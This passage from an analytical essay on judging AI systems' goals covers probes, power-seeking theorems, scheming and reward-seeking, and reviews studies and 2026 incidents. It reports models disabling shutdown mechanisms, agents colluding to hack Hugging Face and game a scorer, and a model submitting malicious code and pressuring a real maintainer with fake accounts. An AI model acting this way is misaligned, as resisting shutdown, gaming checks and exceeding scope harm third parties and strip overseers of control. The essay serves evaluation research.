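An observer who uses probes still has to choose variables. Arghal and colleagues decided in advance that the map should contain walls, open squares, the model and the goal, so their probes could not show that the model was tracking something else. They also had to choose which layers and tokens to read, and what type of probe to use. In the 11-by-11 mazes, a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got 39.1 percent of squares right, about half as many as the best probe. An observer using the best probe could conclude that the model has a fair map of the maze, while one using the linear probe could conclude that it has hardly any map.

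More powerful methods can't be relied on to settle whether any one set of choices is correct. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies attempts to show that a network implements a particular algorithm by matching its activations to the algorithm's steps. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the matching rule can be. It also reports perfect matches for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

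This problem resembles that of utility functions that fit any behavior, and the remedy is similar. The observer has to limit how complicated the matching rule may be, for example by allowing only linear rules. But with a strict limit, the observer may miss information that the network uses in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance this risk against the risk of allowing rules that can match anything. They also found that simpler rules were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the rule needed may indicate something about what a network has learned.

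Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it, just as the world-model theorems don't show that a system uses its model. An experimenter can test for use by editing the activations so that they place the goal on the left. A model that uses them to find the goal should then go left. Arghal and colleagues tried a preliminary version of this test, and editing a single layer at the tokens their probes had read did not work. The model's choices changed only when they edited every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the maze or the one just before its answer. Until a more precise edit works, the decoded maps are evidence of what information the model encodes, but only weak evidence of which goal it is pursuing.

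## What the choices mean for AI threat models

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. Threat models often assume that the system pursues some goal, although researchers have rarely shown that any particular system has that goal. Anyone who relies on such a threat model also relies on choices about actions, outcomes and time horizon, often without stating them.

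### Power-seeking

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that systems with very different final goals would adopt many of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This idea is called instrumental convergence. For example, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants a warm pipe are both better off outside a cage. The argument requires a goal that concerns the world and a time horizon long enough for the means to be useful, so it doesn't apply to a mouse that cares only about its next bite and can't leave the cage until tomorrow.

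In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) study Markov decision processes and measure a state's power by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

Suppose a mouse can go left into a burrow, where it stays forever, or right into a hallway, from which it moves on to one of three rooms and stays there. Each of the five places has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. If rewards are averaged over time with discount factor γ, going left is worth x, the burrow's reward. Going right is worth (1 − γ)h + γm, where h is the hallway's reward and m is the best of the three rooms'. On average h is 1/2 and m is 3/4, and x falls below any given number between 0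 and 1 with a probability equal to that number. The share of reward functions that favor going right is therefore

(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

This is 50 percent for a mouse that looks only one step ahead, 72.5 percent for one with a γ of 0.9, and close to 75 percent for a very patient one. The mouse's tendency to keep its options open comes entirely from how far ahead it looks.

The result also depends on Turner and colleagues' choice to base rewards on states. If rewards could depend on the mouse's whole sequence of moves, including pointless moves inside the burrow, there would be as many sequences that start with left as with right. Drawing a random reward for each sequence would then favor the burrow half the time, however patient the mouse was.

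The word "most" refers to a count of possible reward functions. For a very patient mouse, every reward function that ranks the burrow first has three relabeled versions that rank one of the rooms first. But developers don't choose reward functions at random, and an experimenter who rewards a mouse for returning to its burrow may well get a mouse that returns. The paper also warns that learned policies are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that similar tendencies hold for many decision procedures that could be redirected toward different outcomes, whether or not they are optimal.

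### Whether coherence supplies a goal

These theorems assume a system that has a reward function or can be aimed at outcomes. Another argument is meant to show that any sufficiently capable system will be like this. A mouse that prefers cheddar to brie, brie to Swiss and Swiss to cheddar would give up a crumb for each swap and end up with the cheese it started with, minus the crumbs. According to the argument, a capable system should avoid such losses, and a system that avoids them all acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. The conclusion is that such a system must have a goal, so instrumental convergence applies to it.

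Shah replies that the last step fails because every behavior fits some utility function, even the behavior of a creature that only twitches and has no use for resources. Predicting power-seeking requires the further assumption that the utility function concerns outcomes in the world, which coherence doesn't imply.

AI Impacts accepts much of this but argues that systems still face pressure to become coherent. If a system already cares somewhat about outcomes and its preferences conflict, it has a reason, by its own standards, to remove the conflict, and doing so tends to make it more goal-directed. This argument seems right, but it applies only to systems that already have some goals and can change themselves, and it doesn't establish how strong the pressure is.

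*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) objects to an earlier step in the argument. Suppose a mouse prefers fresh cheese to stale cheese but has no preference between either of them and bread. Someone might get it to swap fresh cheese for bread, then bread for stale cheese. The mouse can prevent this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. It then avoids a sure loss without the complete ranking of options that expected utility requires.

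A power-seeking threat model needs evidence about the particular system or how developers trained it. Training on long tasks is a more plausible source of goals about the world than coherence, because developers reward the system for bringing about outcomes.

### Scheming and reward-seeking

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers systems that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Such a system must understand that it is in training, have a goal that concerns what happens after the training episode ends, and see a high reward now as a means to that goal. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training directly pressures the system to optimize, which may differ from what developers call an episode. He put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent if developers used standard methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to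 scheme.

Suppose an experimenter trains mice in one-day episodes and, after a month, moves those that always went to the cheese into a well-stocked pantry. One mouse wants today's cheese, while another understands the arrangement and wants the pantry. Both go to the cheese every day, so an observer who scores one day at a time gives each the maximum of 0.69 nats for seeking cheese. To tell them apart, the experimenter could cancel the move to the pantry and make sure both mice know. The second mouse would also have to keep its goal for the whole month.

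Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in OpenAI's models. A reward-seeking model tries to get the grader's approval or a high recorded score in the current episode. It may cheat whenever cheating scores well, but it has no reason to give up reward now for influence later. Better grading should therefore improve its behavior, while a schemer might only learn to hide more carefully.

| Threat model | Actions it presupposes | Outcome | Horizon | Error if the frame is wrong |
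|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, with a way to do without either | A state of the world, not the system's own moves | Long enough for resources to pay off | An observer takes an ordinary step in a task for a bid for power, or misses resources spread across many agents |
| Scheming | Behaving well or badly, with some chance to tell when it matters | Power or some other result after training | Beyond the episode | A test that ends with the episode passes a schemer, or an observer takes a trained habit for a long-term plan |
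| Reward-seeking | Satisfying the grader or doing what the user meant, where these differ | Approval or a recorded score | One episode | An observer credits the system with wanting the task done, or calls an honest mistake about the task cheating |

### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave language models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for another. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) report that several models sometimes did this even when explicitly told not to interfere, and that in some conditions a model did it up to 97 percent of the time. They take this as evidence that developers can't rely on being able to interrupt such models. They suggest that training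 may have rewarded getting around obstacles more than following instructions, and they also consider self-preservation as an explanation.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, reexamined the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing shutdown had priority over the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting shutdown.

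The original test could not separate the two readings, because a model that shuts down also leaves its problems unfinished. "All problems solved" and "still running" coincide, like the cheese and the corner in a maze where the cheese never moves. Other versions of the test would separate them:

| Situation | A model that wants the problems solved | A model that wants to keep running |
|---|---|---|
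| Shutdown comes with problems left | Resists | Resists |
| Shutdown comes after the last problem | Complies | Resists |
| Another model will finish the problems | Complies | Resists |

Changing the instructions is less decisive. A model with a mild preference for staying on might still comply once the instructions were clear. Palisade found that models resisted more when the prompt suggested they would never run again, which fits self-preservation. But such a prompt also resembles the many stories in which a machine fights for its life, and the models may have been imitating them.

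For the models and prompts they tested, Rajamanoharan and Nanda have the better explanation of why the models resisted shutdown. Palisade's practical concern still stands, because an operator who needs to stop a system has a problem whether it is trying to survive or just trying to finish some arithmetic. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions might be enough for a system that is trying to finish a task, but operators shouldn't rely on them for one that is trying to survive.

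### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI was running. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be hacked in the required way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. Many had impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

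METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, inferred that the main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. It had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and label every motive it found:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
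| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labeling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

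These labels record what the agents mentioned in their reasoning, which is weaker evidence than a test of what their behavior depended on. An experimenter could tell new agents that Hugging Face holds nothing about the scorer and see whether they still attack the company. METR could not run this experiment on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Something close to the experiment happened by accident. One agent that coordinated many others hoped the company's systems would lead to the programs used in the test, and it appeared to lose interest when its helpers found no connection. But its record ends soon afterward, so it may instead have run out of budget.

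The agents also had a false belief about how they were scored, which affects any judgment about their goal. They had worked out the expected answers early on and would have earned full marks by submitting them. They held back because they thought the scorer would read their records and disqualify them, but OpenAI was not running that check. An observer who assumed the agents knew how the scoring worked would have to conclude that they didn't want to pass.

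### One goal or a thousand

Levine said the goal of hacking the site came from another AI agent. METR's labels only partly support this. A quarter of the 100 agents gave an assignment from another agent as a reason for joining, and nearly all also had a reason connected with their own task.

Several facts support treating the group as the system. Agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and METR saw no free-riding. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. When an agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, another announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. METR judges that the agents together reached milestones that even long-running single agents probably would not have reached.

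However, the sacrifices are weaker evidence of a group goal than they appear, because many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the answer in a forbidden way. Suppose an experiment would raise each of 300 agents' chances of passing by one percentage point, which means three more passes on average. An agent with a 1 percent chance of passing loses almost nothing by volunteering, so even a slight wish to help is enough to make it volunteer. An agent with a 90 percent chance should also volunteer if its goal is the group's success, but not if it mainly wants to pass. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment was over 90 percent confident in its answer, and it deleted its own version of the experiment minutes before submitting because of the risk to its task.

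Jørgensen and colleagues would allow an observer to treat the group as one agent if that simpler model correctly predicted the effects of interventions. It would predict the takeover of the shared file, but not that some agents ignored one another's requests to wait, or that one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. The evidence is consistent with agents that each wanted to pass and were also inclined to help their peers, an inclination that training may have encouraged. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

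The group is still the right system to watch for preventing another attack, because an agent that would have failed alone could succeed with help. Each agent's inclinations matter more for retraining the model, and either task can proceed before the other's question is settled.

### Replaying an incident with different facts

Also in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its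 reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character.

If the model believed this, it made a factual mistake and may not have been willing to harm anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident with different facts. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet.

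After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. With all 16 additions and a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

By the causal test, then, the attack did not depend on the target being simulated. It depended much more on whether the model had an instruction to stop. The model's answers to questions may not reveal what it believed while working, and it often kept asserting that the maintainer was simulated. But its reasons were poor and all favored that conclusion. For example, it cited signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, though many real developers use them, and sometimes cited the date being 2026, though that was the actual date. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, probably aimed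 at completing the task, though they say the motive is difficult to analyze.

Other models also attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm, but how many did so depended on the question they were asked. Six of seven models showed a gap between their answers and their conduct when asked whether a real person would be harmed, but the gap was clear in three when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

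The false belief was more excusable in the four earlier incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put it online.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

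| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
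| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but only Opus 5.5 mainly gave scope or harm as its reason, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might attack. Everitt and colleagues adjusted their scores for ability because of this same problem. The low figures for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, since those models more often suspected an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were made up, so its figure of 32 percent may not carry over to real systems.

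Järviniemi and colleagues rightly recommend that evaluators continue to count bad conduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. They point out that Mythos 5 said so about real people, and that OpenAI has seen such statements in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from real use.

### What the critics get right

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Herbert Terrace, who led a project to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, later found on video that Nim had often been copying his trainers. The paper sees similar weaknesses in scheming research and calls for explicit hypotheses, proper controls and more restraint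 in describing models as if they had human motives.

Much of this criticism applies to the cases above. Palisade's first result showed striking behavior without the comparison needed to explain it, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda supplied that comparison within weeks. METR's vivid quotations from agents can't show how common a motive was, and the labels that might show it are unreliable. AISI's replay holds up better because it changed one set of facts at a time, repeated each condition 25 times and could have produced the opposite result.

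None of the evidence from July 2026 establishes scheming in Carlsmith's sense. The agents at Hugging Face tried to deceive a scorer about their present task, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid detection by people. Mythos 5 seems to have wanted to finish its assignment. The evidence does not rule out scheming either, because neither investigation was designed to find a goal that extends beyond the episode.

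The critics' standard is right for the claim that a system is scheming, but too demanding as a condition for responding at all. The conduct was harmful or could easily have been, and by 2026 there was more than anecdotal evidence that it occurred.

### Assessing harm without settling the goal

An evaluator can assess whether a system steers toward a harmful result without determining its ultimate goal. Suppose someone blocks the hole a mouse uses to get into a pantry, and the mouse finds another. That person can conclude that blocking one hole won't keep the mouse out, whether it is after the flour, the warmth or a place to nest.

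Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) take roughly this approach in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, where they tested whether models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no cases. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) go further and design safeguards that should hold even if a model is deliberately trying to defeat them. Someone using these safeguards doesn't need to decide whether the model is doing so. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

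This approach avoids the dispute over terminal and instrumental goals, but an evaluator still has to choose a frame by deciding which results count as harmful, how long to watch and whether several agents count as one system. The approach also gives little guidance about new situations. If the owner moves the flour to the attic, predicting whether the mouse will stay in the pantry requires knowing what the mouse wants.

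### False alarms and missed goals

Missing a harmful goal can be much worse than suspecting one that isn't there. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. But false alarms delay useful systems, take up researchers' time, and may lead people to ignore later warnings. They can also lead developers to fix the wrong thing, for example by training away a model's supposed fear of shutdown while leaving the confusing instructions in place.

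How confident an evaluator needs to be that a system has a harmful goal depends on the response. Suppose such a goal would cause a loss of 100 units, and either of two responses would prevent it. Cutting the system off from the internet would itself lose 1 unit, and withdrawing the system would lose 40. Compared with doing nothing, cutting it off is worthwhile if the chance of a harmful goal is above 1 percent, and withdrawing it is worthwhile if the chance is above 40 percent.

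Now suppose that 1 system in 100 has the goal, and that a test flags 90 percent of those systems and 5 percent of the others. The probability that a flagged system has the goal is about 15 percent, which is high enough to justify cutting the system off but not withdrawing it. If the test doesn't flag the system, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent, which is too low to justify either response.

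A wrong frame is most misleading when the test result is reassuring. If the goal extends beyond the episode but the test ends when the episode does, the test may flag systems that have the goal no more often than systems that don't. The probability that a system has the goal then stays at 1 percent after a clean result, about ten times what the evaluator believes. The evaluator can't discover this from the test results, because a schemer that passes looks like any other system that passes.

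### What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers can check a conclusion about an AI system's goal only if the report states the frame behind it. The reports by METR and by Järviniemi and colleagues disclose much of their frames and show why each part matters.

| Part of the frame | What to disclose | Example from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Which agents, tools and shared memory count as the system, and how the evaluators selected runs | METR studied agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched |
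| Actions | What the system could do, including stopping, asking for help or reporting a problem | A few agents considered alerting people, but some saw no way to do it |
| Outcomes | What counts as the behavior, and which other outcomes coincided with it | Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as continuing it |
| Time horizon | Limits on each run, and how many runs reached them | Claude Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of 200 runs, so longer runs might have raised its 8% |
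| Hypotheses compared | Rival explanations, and who or what judged between them | Claude Opus 5 classified the results and played the simulated environment, and was also one of the models tested |

The report should also describe the safeguards in place. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off, so the rates it reports don't directly predict what the public versions would do. Readers also need to know what the system had been told about its situation, because a false belief can make a system look as if it has a bad goal.

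Developers have begun to publish more about such events. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases and a framework for reporting them. METR wants investigations to also establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own investigation did not cover that question. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR stated where it believed a removal mattered to its conclusions.

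The most useful thing would be a list of the changes that reversed the verdict and those that did not. For Mythos 5, it would show that an instruction not to attack mattered far more than facts about the target.
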